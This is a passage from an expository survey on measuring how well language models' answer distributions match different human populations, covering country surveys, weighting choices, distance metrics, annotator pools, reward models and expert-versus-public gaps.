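These figures measure relative agreement, so they don't show that tuning brought the models closer to Americans. If a model moves away from both Americans and Jordanians, but further from Jordanians, its relative agreement with Americans still rises. That would fit Sorensen and colleagues' finding that tuned models were further than base models from every national public they tested.

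### Country results from 2025 and 2026

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* covers newer models and far more countries. It compares eight models with 66 countries and regions on 144 World Values Survey questions, using the OpinionQA formula and percentages that the models generated as text. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had the highest average similarity, at 0.862. The older OpinionQA scores were mostly lower, but the difference doesn't measure progress because those scores came from token probabilities and questions from American surveys.

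DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, was closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and furthest from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). China was among the six countries it matched worst. The prompt named no country and asked for percentages based on "your understanding of how humans may respond". The scores therefore measure how closely the model's estimate of people in general matches each country's public.

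The researchers also compared each country with the average human distribution across the survey. Chile had the second-highest similarity to DeepSeek-R1, but the human average matched Chile even better. Chileans' answers are typical of the survey, so almost any moderate set of percentages would match them fairly well. DeepSeek-R1 represented the United States about as well as the human average did, some rich countries better, and most countries worse. For GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Aya-23, the human average matched every country at least as well as the model did.

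Naming the country made a large difference. These are the similarity scores for China and Germany:

| Prompt | GPT-5, China | GPT-5, Germany | DeepSeek-R1, China | DeepSeek-R1, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named, in English | 0.835 | 0.883 | 0.817 | 0.854 |
| No country named, in the national language | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.850 | 0.872 |
| Country named, in English | 0.895 | 0.913 | 0.863 | 0.888 |
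| Country named, in the national language | 0.898 | 0.913 | 0.883 | 0.905 |

When English prompts named no country, GPT-5's similarity score was 0.048 higher for Germany than for China. The gap fell to 0.018 when the prompts named a country. GPT-5 could estimate Chinese opinion much better when asked to, so a lack of information about it was not the main reason for China's low default score.

A model's country of origin is a poor guide to whom it represents. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tested an American model (Gemma3-12B), a Polish one (Bielik-11B) and a Chinese one (Qwen3-4B) on 63 personas, each defined by country, sex, age and education. None of the three was closest to its home country. Qwen's distance from the Chinese personas was 0.436, the largest of any model-country pair. Qwen was by far the smallest model, which may explain part of its poor result. The prompts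 told each model whom to represent, so the distances don't measure the models' default answers.

The researchers then trained Bielik on survey data for the five personas it represented worst, which reduced its error by 16.8 per cent. The worst-matched personas had all been older Americans, but after the training they were all older Chinese people. A score for the United States alone would have shown only the improvement.

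### How researchers build a world population

In all of these studies, researchers construct "the world" from national surveys rather than a random sample of the world's population. Each step of the construction affects the target distribution.

The latest wave of the World Values Survey covers 66 countries and regions, but not France, Italy, Spain, Saudi Arabia or South Africa. Only four of the 66 are in sub-Saharan Africa: Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. The United Kingdom is split into two entries, Great Britain and Northern Ireland. The survey interviews only adults, so weighting countries by total population gives extra influence to adults in countries where children are a large share of the population.

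Weighting countries equally gives Andorra, with about 80,000 inhabitants, as much influence as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Weighting by population gives India and China together more than 40 per cent of the total weight for the surveyed countries. Researchers can also weight countries by sample size unintentionally, by pooling all the respondents without further weighting. Sample sizes vary far less than populations do.

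Averages of country scores also depend on whether countries are weighted equally or by population. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.817 for China, which average 0.857 with equal weights and 0.833 with population weights. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* finds that models generally match several large Asian countries poorly, including China, India and Indonesia, so weighting by population would probably lower the models' global averages.

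Few of GlobalOpinionQA's questions were asked in every country. Ryan and colleagues found that only 245 of the 2,556 had answers from all seven of their chosen countries. A researcher can keep only these questions, which are less than a tenth of the dataset, or pool whichever countries answered each question, which changes the population from one question to the next. For example, if Russia had not answered the democracy question, the equally weighted share for "a strong economy" would have been 44.9 per cent instead of 57.7.

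Even a question answered in every country may not mean the same thing everywhere. One GlobalOpinionQA question asks how satisfied people are with the way democracy works "in our country". Pooling the answers combines Turks' views of Turkey with Americans' views of the United States. A model has no country, so it is unclear what it would be getting right by matching the pooled answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* avoids this problem by leaving out questions that require a nationality.

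The World Values Survey team writes its questionnaire in English and has it translated for each country, so most respondents answer a different wording from the one researchers usually give a model. Part of the measured distance between the model and the respondents may come from this difference in wording. When the prompt named no country, switching from English to Chinese raised DeepSeek-R1's similarity to China by 0.032. This is nearly as large as the gap in English, where the model was 0.037 more similar to Germany than to China.

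The Pew surveys that Shankar and colleagues used were conducted in local languages, but the public files give the questions only in English. The researchers therefore hired translators to put the questions back into languages such as Hindi, Thai and Khmer. They checked the translations carefully, but a model that answers in Hindi still receives questions translated from English, not the original Hindi wording.

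Studies disagree about how much the language of the prompt helps, partly because they use different tests. Durmus and colleagues tested whether asking a question in Russian made the model's answers more similar to Russians' answers than to anyone else's, and found that it did not. The later study tested only whether using a country's language made the model's answers more similar to that country's, and it did in over 82 per cent of 240 comparisons. Both results can be true because a model's answers can become more similar to Russians' while remaining closer to Americans'. The later study also used the survey's own translations, whereas Durmus and colleagues had the model translate the questions and asked native speakers to check them.

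### One pooled distance or many separate ones

Once the groups and weights are fixed, there are still two ways to score a model. A researcher can pool the groups' answers and measure one distance to the total, or measure the distance to each group and average the results. Wu and Bodhwani write the pooled distribution as a weighted sum:

P(y | x) = Σ w_g P(y | x, g)

Here P(y | x, g) is the share of group g that gives answer y to question x, and w_g is the group's share of the population. Each person must belong to exactly one group, so the groups could be countries but not "women, Catholics and people over 65".

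For total variation, Wasserstein, KL and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the distance to the pool is never greater than the average distance to the groups, as long as both use the same weights. If M is the model's answer distribution and P_g is the distribution of group g, then:

d(M, Σ w_g P_g) ≤ Σ w_g d(M, P_g)

This property follows from convexity, which means that the distance to a mixture is at most the weighted average of the distances to its parts. The Wasserstein distance, for example, is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another, measured as probability mass times the distance it moves. Each group has a plan that turns the model's distribution into the group's with the least movement. Carrying out a fraction of each plan equal to the group's weight produces the pooled distribution, and the total movement is the weighted average of the groups' distances. Some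 moves may cancel out, so the distance to the pooled distribution can be lower than this average, but not higher.

On the democracy question, Anthropic's model was below all three countries, so its gaps from them do not cancel when the countries are pooled. With equal weights, it is 56.3 points from the pool and an average of 56.3 points from the countries. A model at 57.7 per cent would match the pool exactly, even though it would be 16 points too high for the United States, 9 too high for Turkey and 25 too low for Russia, an average error of 17 points.

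The same inequality holds if the model gives different answers for different groups and the researcher pools the model's answers too. In Wu and Bodhwani's example of a model that reverses the answers of two groups, the pooled distance is zero under every measure, although the KL divergence within each group is 0.83 nats. An average of zero across the groups' separate distances would rule out such errors, because distances can't be negative and so each one would have to be zero.

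The Jensen-Shannon distance, which GlobalOpinionQA uses, can break the rule that a model is no further from a pooled population than from its groups on average, because taking the square root enlarges small divergences relative to large ones. Suppose 90 per cent of people belong to a group that always says "yes", the rest belong to one that always says "no", and a model always says "yes". With base-2 logarithms, the model's distance is 0 from the first group and 1 from the second, for a population-weighted average of 0.10, but its distance from the pool is 0.23. The Jensen-Shannon divergence follows the rule, at 0.05 for the pool and 0.10 for the average. A world score based on the distance can therefore look worse than the average of the country scores even though every country's answers are the same in both.

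The pooled and separate scores also reward different models. For a model that gives everyone the same answers, the best share for "a strong economy" depends on the goal:

| Goal | Best share for "a strong economy" |
|---|---|
| Match the pool, countries equal | 57.7% |
| Match the pool, by population | 53.0% |
| Smallest average gap, countries equal | 48.7% |
| Smallest average gap, by population | 41.2% |
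| Smallest gap for the worst-matched country | 62.1% |

A model matches the pooled population when its share equals the mean of the countries' shares, but its average gap from the countries is smallest at the median. With equal weights, the median is Turkey's share. With population weights, it is the American share, because more than half of the people in the three countries live in the United States. The model with the smallest average gap would then match the American public exactly, whatever the other two countries' shares were. Averaging separate scores can therefore favour the majority more than pooling does, so separate scores protect smaller groups only if researchers report each one, or at least the worst.

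### Arguments for each target

A national target makes the most sense when a model serves one country, such as when a survey designer uses it to test questions for the Turkish public. National surveys measure this target directly. The main objection is that a country can contain groups with very different views. If a minority makes up 5 per cent of the public and a model matches the majority exactly, the total variation distance from the whole public is at most 0.05, however badly the model represents the minority. This is a practical concern because Shankar and colleagues found that models misrepresented the religious views of minorities in Asia in particular.

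A company that offers the same model everywhere has a reason to prefer a world target, since any national target would make one public the standard for all the others. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* treats the average human distribution as the ideal, on the grounds that no model can match every country at once. But this average may not match any actual society. In the three-country example, the equally weighted figure of 57.7 per cent is 9 points from the nearest country and 25 from the furthest. The average also depends on whether countries are weighted equally or by population, so that each person counts equally, and survey data can't settle that political choice.

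Using a separate target for each group avoids both problems, because it measures how far the model is from each one. It is also the only way to discover an error like the one in Wu and Bodhwani's example, or to notice that training has moved a model's failures from older Americans to older Chinese people. But if one model is better for Russians and another for Americans, someone choosing between them still has to decide whose distance matters more. There is also no natural point at which to stop dividing the population until the groups become too small to measure reliably.

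Where a user's country is known, a model could use a different target for each country, which would remove some of the conflict between national publics. This would not help with disagreements within a country, and stereotyped answers could be mistaken for representative ones. When Anthropic's model answered as a Russian, it called sex outside marriage unacceptable more than twice as often as Russians did.

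## What changes when annotators stand in for the public?

National surveys don't cover many of the judgements that AI companies need, such as whether a text is harmful or which of two answers is better. Companies and researchers instead pay or recruit people, called annotators, to label data or rate model answers.

Annotators supply both the ratings that train a model and the reference labels used to score it. If one narrow pool supplies both, the model can score well by matching that pool rather than the public. Suppose 39 per cent of the pool call a text harmful, while 51 per cent of the public would. A model that has learned the pool's habits gives "harmful" a probability of 0.39, so its total variation distance is zero from the pool but 0.12 from the public. Testing the model on new texts wouldn't reveal this gap if the same people labelled them.

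Training on ratings usually involves a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers annotators prefer and gives each answer a numerical reward. A common formula turns the rewards of two answers, a and b, into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r_a) / (exp(r_a) + exp(r_b))

If 61 per cent of annotators prefer answer a to answer b, a reward model that fits them exactly gives a a reward about 0.45 higher, which preserves the split. But training then pushes the language model towards answers with high rewards, and a always has the higher one. Unless another part of the training limits this push, a 61 per cent preference can become a near-certain answer. This may be one reason tuned models concentrate their probability on a single answer.

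### Reweighting the pool

The shares of 39 and 51 per cent can come from the same labels. In this invented pool, 70 per cent of the annotators are under 35, compared with 30 per cent of the population:

| | Under 35 | 35 and over | Overall share calling the text harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the text harmful | 30% | 60% | |
| Make-up of the pool | 70% | 30% | 39% |
| Make-up of the population | 30% | 70% | 51% |

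Reweighting gives each younger annotator a weight of 0.43 and each older one a weight of 2.33, which changes the majority verdict from "not harmful" to "harmful". The estimate also becomes less precise, because 30 per cent of the annotators determine 70 per cent of the result. With 100 annotators, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, compared with 5 for a representative sample of the same size.

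Young annotator pools are common enough to matter. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety across languages and cultures, the median age was 31.5 for Malay-language raters and 28 for Tamil-language raters.

Reweighting assumes that the annotators in each age group answer like everyone else of that age. Older people who rate texts online for money might not. If 75 per cent of all older people would call the text harmful, but only 60 per cent of those in the pool would, the true share for the whole public is 61.5 per cent. The weighted estimate would still be 51 per cent, and researchers could not detect the error from the pool's data alone.

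Groups with no annotators are a separate problem, because they have no answers to weight. If a missing group makes up 10 per cent of the population and 51 per cent of everyone else call the text harmful, the true share could be anywhere from 46 to 56 per cent. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of how annotators rate AI-generated images, examined the images' safety for different audiences, including children. It had no child annotators, and the other relevant age groups were poorly represented, so the researchers did not compare ratings by age.

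A group can also be missing from the ratings of a single item. Safety evaluations often collect only three to five ratings per item. If five annotators are drawn at random from the invented pool, there is a 17 per cent chance that none of them is over 35.

Researchers also need to know which traits to weight by. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) uses a dataset of toxicity ratings in which religious leaning, age and sexuality had the most statistically significant effects on the scores. Weighting those raters by age and sex alone would not correct any imbalance in religion.

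### Safety ratings by country, age and sex

Datasets often don't record the necessary rater traits. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched for safety datasets that give both raters' demographic traits and their geographical background. Of 1,062 candidate records, eight qualified. One of the eight drew 97 per cent of its raters from a single cultural zone, and none balanced its raters by both cultural background and demographic traits.

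The cultural zones come from the World Values Survey. They group countries by how traditional or secular their people's values are, and by whether those values emphasise survival or self-expression. Saakyan and colleagues first fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences in how strict the raters were and how harmful the items were. They then tested whether adding the raters' traits improved the predictions.

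Age, gender and, where available, ethnicity improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets. Cultural zone also improved them in six, though not the same six. In six datasets, cultural zone still helped after the researchers had accounted for the demographic traits. An annotator pool with the right mix of ages and genders can therefore still misrepresent the views of people in another part of the world.

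Demographic traits reduced the unexplained variation between raters by an average of only 5.25 per cent, and cultural zones by 5.08 per cent. Two raters from the same group can therefore disagree almost as much as two from different groups, so people who choose to become raters could still differ considerably from others in their group.

Small average differences can still change the verdict on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that annotation without adequate cultural coverage would pass about 10 per cent of the items as safe when they are unsafe by some cultural group's standards. They also tested language models as replacements for the missing raters. The models did not reliably reproduce the judgements of raters from different cultures, but they could help find items on which those raters would disagree.

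*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated how a rater pool's make-up affects safety verdicts, using ratings of about 1,000 AI-generated images by 636 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. For each image, the researchers drew five ratings from one demographic group and five from everyone else, averaged each set to get a verdict, and repeated this 100 times. Pools of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged bias in 24 to 28 images that the other raters judged safe. Generation Z raters also flagged more images for bias than millennials or Generation X, but there were no large age differences for explicit or violent images. The effect of an unrepresentative pool therefore depends on the kind of harm.

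*Just a strange pic* found that women gave the images higher average harm scores than men did. The difference was nearly the same after the researchers removed 350 sexual and gender-related items, so the many sexual images showing women were not the main cause.

### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

If annotators' views differ from the public's, the difference may carry over to reward models trained on their judgments. *Reward Model Perspectives*, published in October 2025, looked for such differences in seven open reward models, which the researchers ran between March and November 2024. They recorded each model's reward for each possible answer to a question, then applied a softmax to turn the rewards into a distribution over the answers.

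The study compared these distributions with those of two groups of people. For the US public, it used 493 OpinionQA questions with ordered scales and scored them by Wasserstein distance. For the respondents of PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rate their own conversations with chatbots, it used 27,172 questions and scored them by Jensen-Shannon distance. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

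On PRISM, scores for all respondents combined ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for the larger Pythia model. The choice of reward model affected the score more than the choice of demographic group did. Part of the variation between models may come from the scale of their rewards. If a model gives two answers rewards of 2 and 1, the distribution is 73/27. If it gives them 4 and 2, the distribution is 88/12. If people split 73/27, the total variation distance would rise from 0 to 0.15 even though the model prefers the same answer.

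The study therefore also ranked the demographic groups by how well each model matched them. On OpinionQA, the rankings were fairly similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Agreement was strong for income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80), but weak for ethnicity (0.30) and almost absent for US citizenship (0.05). On PRISM, the correlations for individual traits ranged from 0.08 to 0.66, so the claim that the same pattern holds there has less support. The study also reports the same test statistic, 295.7, as evidence of group differences in both datasets. Two datasets this different are unlikely to produce the same value, so one of the figures may be a mistake.

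The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while people with more extreme political views ranked low. OpenAI's tuned models shifted in nearly the opposite direction, towards educated liberals. But base models that gave nearly equal probability to every answer also matched low-income Americans well, so the reward models' ranking needs to be compared with the ranking that a uniform distribution produces.

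Saakyan and colleagues note that each PRISM participant rates only their own conversation, so no two people rate the same item. A group's score may therefore reflect the subjects its members chose to discuss as well as their opinions on those subjects.

The researchers also tried to steer the reward models by describing the target group in the prompt, using three formats. This had very little effect, and most models matched the groups better without it. If a reward model's preferences come from a narrow pool of annotators, a prompt that describes another group may not be enough to correct them.

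### A hundred labels per item

In some datasets, the model's task is to predict the disagreement between annotators. Nie and colleagues built an early one, ChaosNLI, in 2020, with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. Most items test natural language inference, which means deciding from a short context whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. One context describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is "falling to safety". Fifty annotators called it correct and fifty chose "neither". For the remaining items, annotators chose which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end.

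With so many labels, the researchers could check the usual majority vote among a few annotators. For the inference items, they had chosen cases on which only three of the five original annotators agreed. The larger set of labels gave a different majority answer on 25 per cent of the items from SNLI and 32 per cent of those from MNLI, the two source datasets. Chance alone could produce errors of this size. If 60 per cent of people favour one of two answers, a random panel of five has a 32 per cent chance of producing the wrong majority.

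Nie and colleagues then compared nine models, all long since superseded, with the 100 labels. They also included a uniform answerer and a second group of 100 people who labelled 200 items from each set. These are the results for four of the models, with lower numbers meaning a closer match:

| | Stories, JS distance | Stories, KL | SNLI, JS distance | SNLI, KL | MNLI, JS distance | MNLI, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
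| Uniform answerer | 0.321 | 0.41 | 0.383 | 0.55 | 0.302 | 0.36 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.239 | 0.83 | 0.229 | 0.50 | 0.307 | 0.78 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.213 | 1.39 | 0.221 | 0.49 | 0.311 | 0.87 |
| BART | 0.222 | 1.58 | 0.220 | 0.47 | 0.317 | 0.88 |
| DistilBERT | 0.310 | 1.03 | 0.244 | 0.47 | 0.313 | 0.67 |
| Second group of people | 0.042 | 0.04 | 0.061 | 0.04 | 0.070 | 0.04 |

Whether the models seem to have learned anything useful about disagreement on the stories depends on the metric. RoBERTa-large had the best JS distance of all nine models there, well ahead of the uniform answerer, but its KL divergence was more than three times the uniform answerer's. Nie and colleagues put the human distribution first in the KL divergence, which penalises overconfident models heavily. On SNLI, DistilBERT had the best KL divergence and the worst JS distance of the nine models. On MNLI, every model did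 worse than the uniform answerer under both metrics.

Comparing the two groups of people is informative because each group is large. The JS distance between them was at most 0.07, so sampling error can't explain the models' distances of 0.21 or more.

### The 2025 shared task on disagreement

Few datasets have 100 labels per item. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 15 teams predicted disagreement in four datasets, on sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and language inference. The paraphrase and inference datasets each have only four annotators in total.

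Earlier editions scored predictions by cross-entropy, which equals human-first KL plus the entropy of the human labels. Even a perfect prediction therefore scores worse when annotators disagree. It gets 0.69 nats if they split 50/50 and 0 if they are unanimous. The organisers dropped cross-entropy because earlier work had found that it has several counterintuitive properties. They now use Manhattan distance for irony and inference, where the labels have no order. For a question with one answer per annotator, this distance is twice the total variation distance.

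Wasserstein distance is used for sarcasm and paraphrases, which annotators rate on ordered scales. The choice between it and total variation distance matters most when there are few annotators and many options. For example, four people rated how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" is in meaning to "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5, and answered −3, −1, 4 and 5. Suppose a model predicts −4, −2, 3 and 4, with equal probability on each. Every prediction is one step too low, so the normalised Wasserstein distance is only 0.1, but the total variation distance is 0.75 because the two sets share just one answer.

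The competition also asked teams to predict each annotator's labels. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, did this by showing a language model examples of each annotator's past labels. Combining the individual predictions into a distribution also gave competitive results on the main task.

The circularity is easy to see in this approach because the same four people labelled all 500 paraphrase items, so a system can succeed by learning that one of them tends to give high ratings. Such a system may predict very well how those four people will disagree on new items, but predict poorly how the public would divide. Wu and Bodhwani make the same distinction between research that preserves annotators' disagreement and distributional pluralism, which also requires a match with the shares in a defined population.

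### When the human baseline is itself noisy

Small panels also make it difficult to judge how close a model is to human disagreement. Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, asked five trained student assistants to label passages from speeches as solidarity with migrants, anti-solidarity, a mixture of the two, or neither. Dividing the first two categories into four subtypes each gave ten detailed labels.

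In a version revised in 2026, the researchers also combined the answers of three language models, giving each one vote. They compared the resulting distribution with the human labels on passages that had at least three annotators. For a human baseline, they repeatedly split the annotators at random and measured the distance between the two parts. The total variation distances were:

| | Ten detailed labels | Four broad labels |
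|---|---|---|
| Human annotators against each other | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Three-model ensemble against humans | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Single models against humans | 0.57 to 0.59 | 0.33 to 0.42 |
| Model answers shuffled between passages | 0.75 | 0.59 |

On the detailed labels, the ensemble seems almost as close to the annotators as they are to each other. Kostikova and colleagues conclude that strong models reproduce human-like patterns of disagreement. But a human baseline of 0.45 is very high, and much of it could come from the small number of annotators. Suppose people are evenly divided between two labels, and four annotators are split into two pairs. The expected distance between the pairs is 0.375, even though all four annotators come from the same population.

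This comparison also favors the ensemble, because the distributions used to score it contain more votes than the human pairs do. In the same example, three models that drew their answers from the true 50/50 split would be 0.31 from the four annotators on average, closer than the two human pairs are to each other. A perfect ensemble should therefore beat the human baseline, but the real one fell short of it, so the gap of 0.04 could understate how much worse the models are.

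Adding votes can also improve the score without adding any knowledge. A single model that chose between the two labels at random would have an average distance of 0.5 from the four annotators, while three such models combined would have an average distance of 0.31. This may explain some of the ensemble's lead over the single models.

With the broad labels, the annotators agree much more, and the ensemble's distance is clearly larger than the human one, by about 70 per cent. The models also disagree in different places from people. When the reference label was "mixed", human annotators chose it 42 per cent of the time and the ensemble only 31 per cent. A better baseline would need many more annotators per passage, as in ChaosNLI. Even then, a sample of student assistants would show how well the models match student assistants rather than the German public.

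### Opinion, error or an unclear instruction

Annotators' labels can differ because of mistakes as well as opinions. If 20 per cent of annotators answer a yes-or-no question at random and everyone else says "no", the labels will split 90/10 in favour of "no". A model that always answers "no" would be 0.1 away from the annotators, even though it matches the attentive ones.

Careless annotators are hard to remove when the aim is to measure disagreement, because someone who often disagrees with the others might be careless or might hold a minority view. Nie and colleagues addressed this by mixing in test items on which more than 95 per cent of an earlier group had agreed, and blocking annotators whose accuracy on them fell below 75 per cent. The annotators' accuracy levelled off at about 92 per cent, so even after screening, about 8 per cent of the labels on easy items were probably slips or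 unusual readings. A model that gives a rare answer no probability may therefore be closer to people's considered judgements than its score suggests.

Asking annotators for their reasons gives more direct evidence of whether a label is an error. In VariErr, the inference dataset in the 2025 competition, four annotators explained each of their labels and later judged whether every label and explanation was valid. A label that nobody judged valid was probably an error, while a minority label that others accepted is more likely to be a legitimate reading. The competition used only the first-round labels, so its target distributions still include errors that the later judgements could identify.

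The German study shows how often an apparent model error can be defensible. The researchers reviewed 319 cases since 1990 in which a model chose "anti-solidarity" and the human reference did not. They judged 177 clear mistakes, mostly because the model had attributed a view to a speaker who was criticising it. They found the model's reading plausible in the other 142, or 45 per cent.

Patterns across groups can also help separate opinion from error, since random mistakes wouldn't produce the cultural differences that Saakyan and colleagues found. But such differences could arise if raters in different places understood the instructions differently.

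The meaning of a split among annotators depends on what they were asked. "Do you find this offensive?" calls for an opinion, so a 60/40 split is worth matching. *Pluralis v0.1* instead has annotators judge whether a response encourages harm, illegal acts or danger in the legal and social context of a particular place, and tells them to consult written standards in borderline cases. Some of their disagreement will come from misreading the law or the standards, and there is no reason for a model to reproduce those errors. Stricter standards can raise agreement, but the labels then increasingly reflect the views of whoever wrote the standards. Researchers can test for an unclear instruction by rewriting it and asking the same people again. A split that disappears came from the wording, while one that remains is more likely to be a difference of opinion.

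## How far apart are experts and the public on factual questions?

Experts and the public can differ by 50 percentage points on a factual question, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two models. The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists Express Strikingly Different Views about Science-Related Issues* (2015). In 2014, Pew surveyed 2,002 US adults by telephone and 3,748 US-based members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) online. The AAAS is a general scientific society and publishes the journal *Science*. Four of the questions with large gaps concerned facts:

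| Answer | AAAS members | US adults | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified (GM) food is safe to eat | 88% | 37% | 51 |
| Food grown with pesticides is safe to eat | 68% | 28% | 40 |
| Human activity is the main cause of climate change | 87% | 50% | 37 |
| Humans have evolved over time | 98% | 65% | 33 |

These figures are more than a decade old, so they show how large a gap can be rather than what people think now. The gaps are also among the largest in a survey of 13 issues, some of which concerned values or policy, such as whether to use animals in research.

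### Three models on genetically modified food

Suppose that three models call GM food safe with probabilities of 0.90, 0.37 and 0.625. The table treats every answer other than "safe" as a single category and gives two measures, total variation (TV) and human-first KL divergence in nats:

| Probability of "safe" | TV from experts | TV from public | KL from experts | KL from public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
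| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.002 | 0.83 |
| 0.37 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.625 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The model at 0.90 matches the experts almost perfectly and the public very poorly, while the model at 0.37 does the reverse. The model at 0.625 is halfway between the two groups, and no model can be closer than 0.255 to both.

The halfway model is equally far from the experts and the public by total variation, but it is closer to the public by KL and by Jensen-Shannon distance (0.22 from the public and 0.26 from the experts). KL and Jensen-Shannon both depend on the ratios between probabilities. The model gives answers other than "safe" about three times as often as the experts do, while none of its probabilities differs from the public's by a factor of more than 1.7.

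An average over many questions can hide a gap of this size. If one question in ten resembled the one about GM food and the two groups agreed on the other nine, a model that matched the experts on every question would have an average distance of 0.05 from the public. It would score very well against either group, even though on one question in ten it gave the public's most common answer far less often than the public did.

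### Economists and average Americans

Economics has gaps of a similar size. *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compared a panel of economists with a representative sample of the US population and found that the share who agreed with a statement differed by 35 percentage points on average. The comparison covered 19 questions and 41 senior economists, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. About three-quarters of the public thought that a "Buy American" policy was good for manufacturing employment, compared with 11 per cent of the economists.

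Sapienza and Zingales found that economists and the public differed most on the topics that economists had studied most and agreed on most. The choice of reference population therefore matters most where experts are nearly unanimous.

Part of a measured gap can come from differences in wording. According to Sapienza and Zingales's online appendix, the public judged whether most students would be better off if the government spent its education money on school vouchers. The economists judged a longer statement, which explained that public school students could use the money at any private or public school of their choice. Some people might accept one statement and reject the other. Pew asked both groups whether GM food was safe, so its comparison on that question doesn't have this problem.

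"Uncertain" answers pose the same problem here as "not sure" answers do in opinion surveys. The Economics Observatory, a website about economic research, describes a later comparison on ten statements that measures agreement only among people with a clear opinion. Leaving out the others can have a large effect. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, collected the answers of economists on three panels run by the Clark Center in Chicago, including the US panel that Sapienza and Zingales used. Across all the questions, the economists agreed or strongly agreed in 46 per cent of cases, disagreed or strongly disagreed in 15 per cent, were uncertain in 21 per cent, and gave no opinion or abstained in 18 per cent. Among those who took a side, agreement rises to 76 per cent. A model that agreed 76 per cent of the time would match the economists if only those who took a side were counted, but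 would be 0.30 away if everyone were counted.

Weighting experts' votes by their confidence, as the Kent Clark Center does in its poll *AI, Innovation and Society*, gives another target. Suppose six economists agree with a statement, each with a confidence of 5 out of 10, and four disagree, each with a confidence of 9. The share in agreement is 60 per cent unweighted but 45 per cent weighted, so the majority shifts from agreement to disagreement.

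### Who counts as an expert

The AAAS is open to anyone, so its members are not necessarily experts on the question they are asked. In an editorial carried by GMWatch's *GMO Free USA questions the findings of a survey* (2015), the campaign group GMO Free USA objected that Pew had not tested what the scientists knew about genetic modification. The 88 per cent figure does come from members of a scientific society rather than from food-safety specialists specifically, but the objection gives no reason to think that specialists would be less likely to call GM food safe.

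A broad definition of "expert" can hide differences between specialists and other scientists. Pew's figure of 87 per cent on climate change covers all AAAS members. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the members studied climate and 97 per cent of those specialists blamed human activity. About 86 per cent of the other members would then have blamed it. A model at 0.87 would match the AAAS members exactly but be 0.10 from the climate specialists.

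Surveys about AI show that the choice of expert group can matter a great deal. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33 per cent of AI practitioners and 10 per cent of the public had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. In a 2025 Pew survey with comparable questions, the figures were 56 per cent of experts and 17 per cent of the public. The two expert groups are 23 points apart, as far as the practitioners are from the public in their own survey. Differences in wording and timing may explain some of this gap, but a model that matched the practitioners would score poorly against Pew's experts.

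Expertise can also mean a record of accurate predictions instead of knowledge of a field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares AI experts and the public with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well at predicting world events. All three groups answered the same questions in April and May 2026:

| Answer about the effects of AI | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
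|---|---|---|---|
| Positive overall for the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

On relationships, a model that matched the AI experts would be 0.02 from the public but 0.18 from the superforecasters. The three groups also differed on when an AI system would have an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. These are forecasts, so events will eventually show which group was closest.

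Expert opinion can also change quickly. The institute asked the same people twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25, which widened the gap from 0.68 to 0.81. A model whose answers stayed the same could therefore stop matching the experts within a year.

Experts and the public can have similar expectations and still disagree widely about policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports predictions about the US economy from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. According to its abstract, the median forecast in every group was annual growth of 2.5 per cent, though the distributions may differ. However, 57.1 per cent of the public supported a government job guarantee,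 compared with only 13.7 per cent of the economists.

### Who joins the field and who replies

People's beliefs can influence their choice of profession. Someone who expects AI to change the world has more reason to study it than someone who expects it to fail. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasting, warns that expert surveys may therefore contain too many optimists. High agreement among specialists could come from what they have learned, from who chose to specialise, or from both. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations, and following people from before they entered the field would be more informative.

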